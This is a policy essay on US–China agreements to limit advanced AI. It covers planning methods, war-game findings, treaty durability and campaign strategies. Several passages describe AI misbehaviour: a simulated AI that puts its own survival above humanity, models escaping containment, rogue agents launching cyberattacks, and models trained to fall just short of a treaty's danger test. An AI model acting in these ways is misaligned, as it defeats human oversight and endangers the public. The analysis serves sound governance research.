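| Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips | MIRI's draft, Plan A, limits on chips | Someone trains a near-frontier model on a few hundred |
| Both governments come to fear uncontrolled AI | All of them | A serious accident changes neither government's position |
| Inspectors can find nearly all existing chips | MIRI's draft, Plan A | Sales records show many more chips than owners have registered |
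| Developers can contain expert-level AI | Plan A | A model escapes from a data centre with the security Plan A requires |
| Later governments keep the agreement | MIRI's draft, Plan A | A leading presidential candidate promises to withdraw |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves time to act, and the last one might give a few months' warning. The second signpost has arguably had a mild test already. In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel but not on any limits to development.

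The method works only on assumptions that somebody notices. Dewar recalls a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning seemed surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Plans also introduce new assumptions. For example, Plan A's limit on robots assumes that officials can determine how much each robot counts toward it. AI Futures Project admits that robots have no natural measure of performance comparable to a chip's operations per second.

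In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a group imagines that the plan has already collapsed, and each member writes down why. For a US–China agreement, one person might write that a new president withdrew during a recession, and another that the two governments deadlocked for three years over one training method while engineers moved to a country outside the agreement. Neither cause has to appear in the plan's text. The exercise also lets junior staff criticise a plan without seeming disloyal. In experiments that Deborah Mitchell and colleagues published in 1989, people gave longer explanations for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Longer explanations are not necessarily better, and a premortem does not show how likely each cause is.

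Writing a detailed scenario forces planners to decide what happens between the steps. AI Futures Project argues that most rival plans are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which makes their contradictions hard to find. Writing its own scenario led the group to a dilemma about weapons that it has not resolved. If the United States and China agree not to build AI-designed superweapons, a state that builds them secretly could gain a military advantage, but without an agreement, the two countries may start an arms race that could destroy the planet.

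But a scenario follows only one path, which its writers choose. Plan A assumes that the United States chooses well, so it leaves out what may be the most likely failure. Writing several scenarios reduces this problem. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describe five futures for advanced AI, including one in which capabilities plateau and one in which self-improving systems advance very quickly. A policymaker can then check whether a policy makes sense in each.

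### What role-played exercises have found

In a role-played exercise, people with conflicting goals make the decisions that a scenario's authors would otherwise make. Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from an unstructured exercise in 2017, has one of the longest records. A game usually has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China, and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

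In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep some choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, using dice for uncertain ones, and a team that builds the most advanced AI must roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When governments began to negotiate near the end of a race, they usually failed to find terms both sides would accept. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a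 few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead.

Two other findings bear on how an agreement might decay. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes turned to other goals in later turns. Military buildups could also be less destabilising than developing cyberattack capabilities, perhaps because teams built up their forces openly but could hide their cyber work.

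These games are poor evidence of how often real governments would cheat. The paper relies on the recollections of three facilitators who had also designed the game, and written records covered only 17 of the 43 games. Some findings are partly products of the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments fell behind. A player who cheats in the final half hour also doesn't have to face voters or years of retaliation. At least 39 games included AI experts, but none of the in-person games took place in China, so when Chinese companies and their government acted as one, the players may have been showing what Europeans and Americans believe about China.

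The finding about late talks deserves more weight because the reason for it also applies outside the game. Negotiators with little time cannot develop and test a way to check whether the others are keeping their promises. In the invented schedule above, that work took longer than the treaty.

AI Futures Project's exercises start closer to the crisis. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. It was based on the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, in which AI surpasses the best human researchers by the end of 2027. About a dozen people played roles that included a US president, his chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival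 ahead of what was right for humanity.

The group has also varied which government takes the danger seriously. In one game, a worried and unusually competent American administration proposed a pause, and humanity won easily. China made a counterproposal but could not persuade even Brazil to support it. In another game, China was worried and competent, and the AIs won easily. China had too little compute and influence to make the United States negotiate. Two games prove little, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence. Still, they suggest that Plan A depends more on its assumption about American leaders than on any assumption about Chinese ones.

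RAND, the American research organisation where Dewar's method originated, uses shorter exercises to study crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they thought the United States had no adequate plan for a rogue AI. An international agreement could fail if one government blamed the other for an attack that neither had ordered and retaliated, a risk that a planner who read only the treaty's clauses could easily miss.

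### Counting past failures

Planners can use past agreements to estimate how likely a new one is to fail, but the estimate depends on which agreements they count. Four nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow (the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START and New START) each stayed in force for at least 15 years. The 1994 deal with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran both collapsed within ten years. The ten-year survival rate is 100% for the first group, zero for the second and 67% for all six. A US–China agreement on AI would have a balance of power similar to the first group's, but it might require concessions as large as those in the second.

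This count leaves out efforts that failed before a treaty took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it, and many other negotiations never produced a text. A treaty can also survive while a member violates it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention that banned such weapons. AI Futures Project would like someone to study these rates more seriously, including how Plan A differs from older agreements. The main difference is that Plan A is a much bigger agreement, which is a good reason to expect it to be less durable than START.

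### Where extra effort helps most

Planners can combine such estimates by multiplying them. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the steps before it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Plan's overall chance if only this step rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The governments reach an agreement | 0.3 | 13.4% |
| Verification is adequate | 0.8 | 11.3% |
| The agreement survives for ten years | 0.6 | 11.8% |
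| The governments end the restrictions successfully | 0.7 | 11.5% |

The plan has about a 10% chance of success (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7), even though three of its four steps are more likely than not to succeed. Raising a step's probability by 0.1 helps most at the weakest step, reaching an agreement, where it adds 3.4 percentage points to the plan's chance of success. The same increase in verification adds only 1.3 points. If all the steps are equally hard to improve, planners should work on reaching an agreement first.

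Raising the probability of verification by a point probably does not cost the same as raising the probability of agreement by a point. A few million dollars might noticeably improve inspection equipment but do nothing to change a president's mind. With these numbers, verification is the better investment if a point of verification costs less than three eighths as much as a point of agreement.

The steps also affect one another. Suppose negotiators win a signature by accepting weaker inspections, which raises the chance of agreement from 0.3 to 0.4 but lowers the chance of adequate verification from 0.8 to 0.6. The plan's overall chance stays at 10.08%, and any larger concession would reduce it. Or suppose a campaign persuades some reluctant governments to sign, but an agreement with them has only a 0.3 chance of lasting ten years. The extra 0.1 chance of agreement then adds 1.7 percentage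 points to the overall chance instead of 3.4, about as much as adding 0.1 to the chance of survival would. Better verification can also make agreement more likely, since a government may sign more readily if it expects to catch cheating.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose a successful plan is worth 100 and a world with no agreement is worth 40. Once the governments have signed, the plan has a 33.6% chance of success. If a failed agreement is worth 50, perhaps because researchers used the time well, signing is worth about 67. If a failed agreement is worth zero, because a worse race follows, signing is worth only about 34, which is less than having no agreement. Signing and not signing are equally good when a failed agreement is worth just under 10. A planner who fears a result below that should improve verification and durability before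 trying to make a signature more likely, even though agreement is the weakest step.

### If superintelligence is not near

All these plans assume that superintelligence could arrive soon enough to justify preparing an international regime now. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a well-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Similarly, a model that passes a law exam cannot immediately do a lawyer's job. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

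Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would focus on making society resilient to accidents and misuse. They think denying most people access to powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories, but less so for an intelligence explosion, which would require only a handful of AI companies to use their own products for research. They already use them to write code. Sceptics can reply that AI research has bottlenecks too, since experiments take time and compute however quickly an AI writes the code for them. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his July interview, Kokotajlo answers that deep learning, the method behind today's models, has overcome every supposed barrier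 within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that models need far more data than people to learn something, but that this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to stop, but it does not show that progress will reach superintelligence by 2030 or that people would be unable to control the result.

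If the sceptics are right, the harm each plan does depends on what it forbids. Plan A's ceiling would have little effect if AI approached it slowly anyway, so the main drawbacks would be inspections, lost secrecy and political effort. MIRI's draft would do far more harm, because it would stop companies from training models larger than some that existed in 2025, whether or not those models were a step towards dangerous AI.

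Starting an agreement early also makes it more likely to fail before it is needed. At the constant 9% yearly risk of failure calculated above, an agreement that began in 2029 would have only a 22% chance of surviving until 2045. If superintelligence arrived then, the agreement would probably have already collapsed. But if governments waited, they would have more chips and chip factories to find when they began.

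The two camps could still agree on much early work. Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. The judgements below assume the normal-technology view is correct.

| Step | Still worthwhile? |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and a US–China channel | Yes: AI-enabled cyberattacks and accidents can cross borders without superintelligence |
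| Whistleblower protection and expert officials | Yes: ordinary regulation needs both |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes, though commercial security might be enough |
| Tracking AI chips | Partly: it helps to catch smugglers, but a complete register would matter less |
| Joint tests of inspection methods | Partly: as inexpensive insurance against being wrong |
| A shared ceiling on capabilities | Probably not: it would restrain little and could let each country obstruct the other's industry |
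| A halt on training and research | No: it would give up useful AI for little extra safety |

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* claims there is no business-as-usual scenario, because wide use of existing AI could already change work and culture. Kokotajlo similarly expects that freezing AI at today's level would still bring a change as large as the internet over 20 years, which is surprisingly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Governments would need rules for AI in either case, but not rules that stop its development. A government that cannot decide between the two views could start with the first three steps and test inspection methods, and leave a halt until the evidence of danger is stronger, though that evidence may come too late for a halt to work.

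### The failures in order of likelihood

This section ranks failures by how likely each is to defeat a negotiated plan such as Plan A or MIRI's draft, using the planners' own estimates where they give any.

1. No agreement. The 5–20% estimate for Plan A implies at least an 80% chance that nothing like it happens, and MIRI's draft lacks political support too. *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. It sees no obviously stronger case against an AI deal than there was in the late 1940s against limiting nuclear weapons, and it thinks the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was not hopelessly far from working. But that plan failed, and the two countries did not sign a treaty restricting nuclear tests until 1963. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot count on another 17.

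2. Breakdown. One of Plan A's authors puts the risk of collapse or serious impairment at 35–40% in the first five years. A halt's simpler rule may be easier to keep than Plan A's ceiling, but governments would have to keep it for longer. They could also lose interest in either kind of agreement, as some teams did in Intelligence Rising.

3. Secret violation. In Plan A's story, the authors give a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory, although AI Futures Project says that many of its staff had different intuitions about this. Players in Intelligence Rising cheated much more often than that, but the two findings are compatible, because most attempts to cheat could fail. A reader of AI Futures Project's newsletter objects that China might sign and cheat even with little hope of winning, since the agreement would slow the United States in any case. For MIRI's draft, hidden research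 is a bigger worry than hidden data centres.

4. Abuse of the regime's own power. This comes last because a regime has to exist before anyone can abuse it, but the harm could be the hardest to undo. MIRI rates lock-in as the largest of the four risks from its preferred halt. Critics of Plan A's surveillance would probably move abuse higher. Kokotajlo sees a similar danger in unrestrained AI, because a president could not easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home but might be able to use superintelligence. Role-played exercises are especially likely to miss this failure. Early versions of Intelligence Rising included other teams, but players with neither advanced AI nor authority over it rarely had much effect on the outcome. Citizens under an abusive regime would be in the same position.

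## Getting to a first agreement

Governments may fail to reach an agreement on AI for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Their leaders may not believe that AI is dangerous. They may believe it but expect the other side to cheat. Or they may fear the danger and trust the inspectors, but still disagree about which side should gain more.

A planner can work out why a government refuses an agreement by asking what offer would change its mind. If it would refuse even with perfect, free inspections, distrust is not the main obstacle. If it would also refuse terms that kept it exactly as far ahead or behind as it is today, it probably doubts the danger, because a government that feared AI would be willing to postpone its further benefits.

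Trump's remarks after the September summit show how the test works. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. He added that a country in the lead does not open up its technology. Even perfect inspections would not satisfy him, because they require the openness he rejects. Earlier that month he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which suggests he also doubts the danger.

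Leaders sometimes exaggerate such doubts to get better terms, so their spending may be a better guide to what they believe than their speeches. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Few leaders deny that AI poses some danger. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to worry that terrorists could use a powerful model to make a biological weapon. But that worry leads to controls on who may use a model, and leaders will accept a limit on development only if they fear what their own laboratories might build.

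Distrust is easiest to see in people who already accept the danger. Hunt recalls in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. In the US Senate, opinions on China do not follow party lines. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while the Republican James Lankford supported talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, worries about a cycle of retaliation. Officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese database reported a backdoor in it.

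### Terms that attract one side and repel the other

Friedman's main objection to Plan A concerns how it divides the gains. He argues that Plan A treats a shared fear as if it were a bargain that both governments would want to keep. To attract China, Plan A offers access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way of containing China. Verification would not make either division acceptable to the side that objects to it.

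Others can also block the bargain. Friedman points out that Congress controls American legislation and spending, that courts would hear the companies' claims about their property, and that a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would each want something in return for helping to control the chip supply.

An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose the two countries are dividing 100 points of influence over the future, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Both expect a race to end with 70 points for the United States and 30 for China if there is no catastrophe, and both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in a race and 5% under an agreement. A race is then worth 56 points to the United States and 24 to China. An agreement is worth 95 points in total, 15 more than a race, so both countries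 gain from any terms that give the United States between about 59% and 75% of the influence.

Now suppose each country is more confident. The United States expects to win 85 points in a race, and China expects to win 50. With the same risks, the race is worth 68 points to the United States and 40 to China. Together that is 108, but an agreement is worth only 95, so no terms satisfy both. Friedman is right that verification would not help here, because even if it removed all the risk from the agreement, there would be only 100 points to share. The two governments would have to put the risk of a race at at least about 30% for any deal to be possible.

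2026 looks more like the second case. Trump claims the US leads China by one to two years. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, puts the lead at eight months and says China believes it can close the gap.

The best reply to Friedman is that fear increases what the two countries stand to gain from an agreement, and that they can divide the terms between them. Under Plan A, the United States keeps its advantage in compute and China gains access to algorithms, so each gets part of what it wants. The numbers support this reply only if both governments become much more frightened than they are now. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, and he has a point, because Plan A relies on frightening events to change minds and does not explain what happens if only one government changes its mind.

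The balance would also change after signing, which the reply does not account for. If Chinese companies caught up under the agreement, China could threaten to leave and demand better terms. American officials would foresee this in 2029 and might refuse to sign for that reason alone. Fixing the ratio of compute for the life of the agreement would reduce the problem, as would limiting American concessions to ones the United States could take back.

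Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to offer, but experts disagree about whether it should. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between those who think safety talks require looser controls and those who think they require controls at least as tight as today's. Most of the American proposals below exclude chips from the talks. This keeps an early dialogue from turning into a trade negotiation, but it leaves the United States with little to offer in return for a real limit.

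### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946, when only the Americans had atomic bombs. An American report published that March proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the idea, took a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

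Baruch wanted controls first, with the United States agreeing to stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out the controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto.

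Each order put one country at a disadvantage. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its research while the Americans still had the bomb and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

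A better schedule might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may not have accepted any schedule that ended it. Negotiators often argue about the order of steps when they actually disagree about the result.

A dispute over AI could take the same form. Washington might demand inspections of Chinese data centres before it relaxes any chip controls, and Beijing might demand the chips before it admits inspectors. The usual answer is to divide both concessions into small stages. If each concession is worth nine points and the two governments exchange them in nine equal parts, whoever moves first risks one point instead of nine. Friedman favours this kind of approach, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. He would make the full Plan A a distant final stage. Small stages are slow, though,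 and some steps do not divide well, such as sharing an American algorithm, which the United States cannot take back once China has studied it.

### Talks without bargaining

Governments can begin with measures that don't depend on trading concessions. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also share ways of testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens or evade human control.

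Such exchanges carry some risk, because a test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build it. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would accept revealing a little of this knowledge in return for a large gain in safety. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Chinese officials could also share what they have learned from four years of running a system that requires companies to register and test their models.

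Parallel safety does not require either side to trust the other's promises. Officials who have worked on a risk can discuss it in more detail than those who have only prepared a statement, so American officials could learn from such discussions how well their Chinese counterparts understand a danger. At present, each side has reason to assume that the other has abandoned safety in order to win, which makes racing look sensible.

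The weakness of Sheehan's approach is that each country would take only the precautions it wanted anyway. If a test delayed a new model by three months and mainly protected people abroad, neither government would have much reason to require it alone. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), adopts Sheehan's idea and rules out bargaining more firmly. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. The experts would start with the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models. Nor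 would they press China to restrict the models it releases openly, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies.

They care a good deal about who attends. The United States sent a technical team to Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the time, recalls the Chinese side complaining about chip controls.

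MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Each government already thought human control was wise, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. The example also shows how little this method can deliver, because the statement took a year and required neither government to change its plans. The two countries had recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023, according to Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

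Experts are not very hopeful about faster progress. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a survey in which specialists in US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, where an agreement already exists, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Participants in unofficial US–China talks were more optimistic about almost every topic, perhaps because they know the subject better or because people who expect talks to fail do not join them.

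Technical talks would be more valuable if they produced a common way of measuring danger. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by an American undergraduate, notes that American and Chinese engineers already draft AI standards in the same international committee. The essay suggests testing new models against three limits: no AI should improve itself without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, so regulators could apply such tests more easily now than in a few years. Governments could agree on how to run the tests before agreeing on what to do about the results.

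### Pressure first, limits later

McGuire thinks dialogue alone will fail. He wants the United States to hold narrow talks on safety while tightening its chip controls as far as possible. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18–24 months. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught and punished. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over mutual constraints, but he puts such constraints at the end of his strategy and does not want Trump to seek an agreement now.

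His strategy addresses a real obstacle to agreement, both countries' belief that they can win. In the example above, suppose pressure cut what China expects from a race to 20 points, down from 50, while the United States still expected 85. The race would then be worth a combined 84 points, less than the 95 from an agreement, and a deal would be possible again. China's dependence on American technology makes this plausible. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms do.

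But a longer lead would also raise American expectations. If the United States came to expect 95 points, the two countries would need 92 between them and would have only three left to gain. Trump already gives the lead as his reason for refusing to slow down, and doubling it seems unlikely to make him more willing. McGuire's strategy therefore depends on an American government accepting limits when it had the least need to. The pressure could also lead China to build its own supply chain faster, which would make inspections harder.

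### A treaty that waits for a danger signal

A conditional treaty would let governments sign now and accept limits only if an agreed sign of danger appeared. The former British AI minister Jonathan Berry has made a related call for global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

Governments can sign a conditional treaty without first agreeing on how likely the danger is. Suppose a country would lose 10 points by halting AI development, but the halt would save it 40 if AI proved dangerous. A government that puts the danger at 10% would reject an immediate halt, because it would give up 10 points for an expected saving of 4. But if a reliable signal would appear in time, the same government should sign a treaty that requires a halt only after the signal. It would then halt only if the danger was real, for a net gain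 of 30 points, so the treaty has an expected value of 3 points. For a government that puts the danger at 60%, the expected value is 18. The sceptical government would still gain from signing if false alarms were possible, as long as the chance of one in a safe world was below a third.

Choosing which signal should oblige governments to stop is hard. It might be a model completing a set of AI research projects without human help, or escaping from a secure test site. Companies would know the test and could train their models to fall just short of it. A government might also hide a result that would oblige it to stop. The signal would have to come early as well, since a treaty that needed three months to get inspectors into place would be useless if an intelligence explosion took two months. Chip registers and trained inspectors would therefore have to be ready in advance.

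The two governments would also have to decide who declares that the signal has appeared. If both must agree, either can keep the treaty's limits from taking effect when they are needed. If one can act alone, the country that is behind has a reason to declare the signal just to stop the leader. It would be better to have a panel of testers from both countries and a rule that limits begin automatically after a failed test, though the panel would need access to models that companies have not released.

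States have used automatic triggers before. The 1936 London naval treaty let its members build bigger battleships if outsiders exceeded the limits, and Britain, France and the United States used this clause in 1938. This was an easier case because the clause relaxed a restriction that the navies disliked. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a warning, since it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it and is still not in force.

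R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any formal limits that inspectors cannot easily check. It contrasts Japan, which openly left the interwar naval treaties, with the Soviet Union, which secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The countries that obeyed the biological weapons ban did not know they needed to respond. This is a strong reason to finish the inspection system before the limits begin, which a conditional treaty allows. It is a weaker reason to sign nothing, because countries without a treaty also face secret programmes and have fewer rights to look for them.

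### Starting with parliaments

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan aims to change what politicians want. Campaigners design policies against superintelligence, then brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a public position. National laws would come first, and enough of them would create pressure for a treaty. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) explains that governments will not accept the burdens of such a treaty unless they understand the danger, and that hardly anyone had been telling lawmakers about it.

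ControlAI's reported results are impressive for a small group. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. By 5 May, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, about 16 months after three or so staff began approaching them without any contacts. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and finds it among the fastest. The comparison comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, who declare the conflict of interest.

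lgonza's comparison of ControlAI with the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, is somewhat too generous to ControlAI. It gives ControlAI about 94 signatories a year and the People's Pledge about 87, but the People's Pledge figure counts only members of the House of Commons. ControlAI's figure includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about 46 members of the House of Lords, and only about 35 signatories a year came from the Commons. ControlAI still does well against Zero Hour, a climate campaign that counted members of both houses at Westminster. On that count, ControlAI gained about 70 signatories a year and Zero Hour gained 45.

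The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is well short of a ban. Some politicians have since gone further. More than 70 members of both houses have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law against developing superintelligence and an international agreement to prevent it, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to damage British security by overpowering or getting around the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

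The bill will probably not become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that it lacks the government's support and that the government has rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Burnham does seem worried, though. He told a committee of lawmakers that AI was at a "tipping point", and he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will lead the group. This is not all ControlAI's doing, because the government's AI Security Institute has given him similar warnings.

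Britain cannot make the most important agreement, which would need the United States and China. ControlAI's American operation, with little more than one full-time member of staff, had met 18 members of Congress by May. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed their own ban on superintelligence, but Trump opposes much milder measures. ControlAI's plan also depends on a democratic process, so it gives campaigners no obvious way to persuade Beijing. Even if the plan convinced an American government to seek an agreement, China might not join.

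### Starting with companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would begin with the AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps, according to a summary by the Indian news agency ANI. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

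Evaluators inside a company could examine a model long before its release and see what the company knows. That would give governments better evidence of danger, and inspectors might later use the same methods. This work could begin before any legislature acts. The Jakarta Post argues that politicians can no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as the views of outsiders, since the heads of several leading AI companies have joined those calls.

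The later steps are harder. A company can ask its evaluators to leave. Rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law unless the government gives them permission, and customers could move to whichever company stays out. Chinese laboratories have made no matching promise. The last step, global cooperation, requires the agreement between governments that planners are trying to reach, and the essay's opening steps affect it only indirectly.

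Legal backing would make the first step more durable. In June Amodei had already called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for an agency that could block dangerous models, as American regulators do with unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that moving more slowly towards superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. This goes too far, because a delay is useful if researchers make progress or governments negotiate during it. But he is right that slower development would still lead to superintelligence unless somebody decides otherwise.

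### Whether crises open the way

Many planners expect a frightening event to persuade governments to reach a first agreement, which arguments have not done. In the standard example, McGuire says American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, after which the two countries agreed on a hotline and a limited ban on nuclear tests within nine months.

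Fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis made American and Soviet leaders willing to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but much of the groundwork came before the crisis, and the text was nearly ready. In 1959 both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. They had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain presented a draft of the limited version in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. The treaty still left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

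Other crises have not led to arms control. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban crisis, but overlooks 1969, when border fighting made them fear a Soviet nuclear attack. They began border talks with Moscow but did not take up arms control.

Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused the agreement. An earlier shock may have helped. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public.

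The incident channel followed the attack, in September. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent's description of the channel on 10 November did not make clear whether it was working yet. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two countries still had to settle the details. By late November, neither had accepted any limit on development.

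This record shows that leaders can start talking without a disaster, and that one serious incident need not produce limits within four months. The attack may have had some effect, since nobody knows what the September summit would have produced without it. The record is also no guide to what a worse event would do, because this attack hit a company, whereas in 1962 the leaders feared for their cities. Limits could still arrive within the Cuban timetable, since nine months after the attack will be April 2027.

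Legislators reacted sooner than presidents. Mondaq places Sobel's bill in the context of the summer's incidents, and Miotti saw the public outcry after an Anthropic engineer resigned in September as a chance to seek a ban. But RAND's exercise suggested that a crisis can also set governments against each other if one blames another for what an uncontrolled system did.

Nobody should plan to wait for such an event. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that military AI errors would keep killing people until a catastrophe forced everyone to reconsider, and he urged governments to prepare before then. A draft treaty, a list of data centres and an agreed way to investigate attacks would be useful in a crisis and do little harm if none came.

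### Choosing a first move

There may be more than one obstacle at once. Trump appears both to doubt the danger and to value the US lead in AI, so inspections alone will not persuade him to agree. Joint work on tests is probably the best use of the present dialogue, because it could change beliefs and provide the signal for a conditional treaty without requiring a concession from either side. It should not replace bargaining for long, since test results cannot settle who gains.

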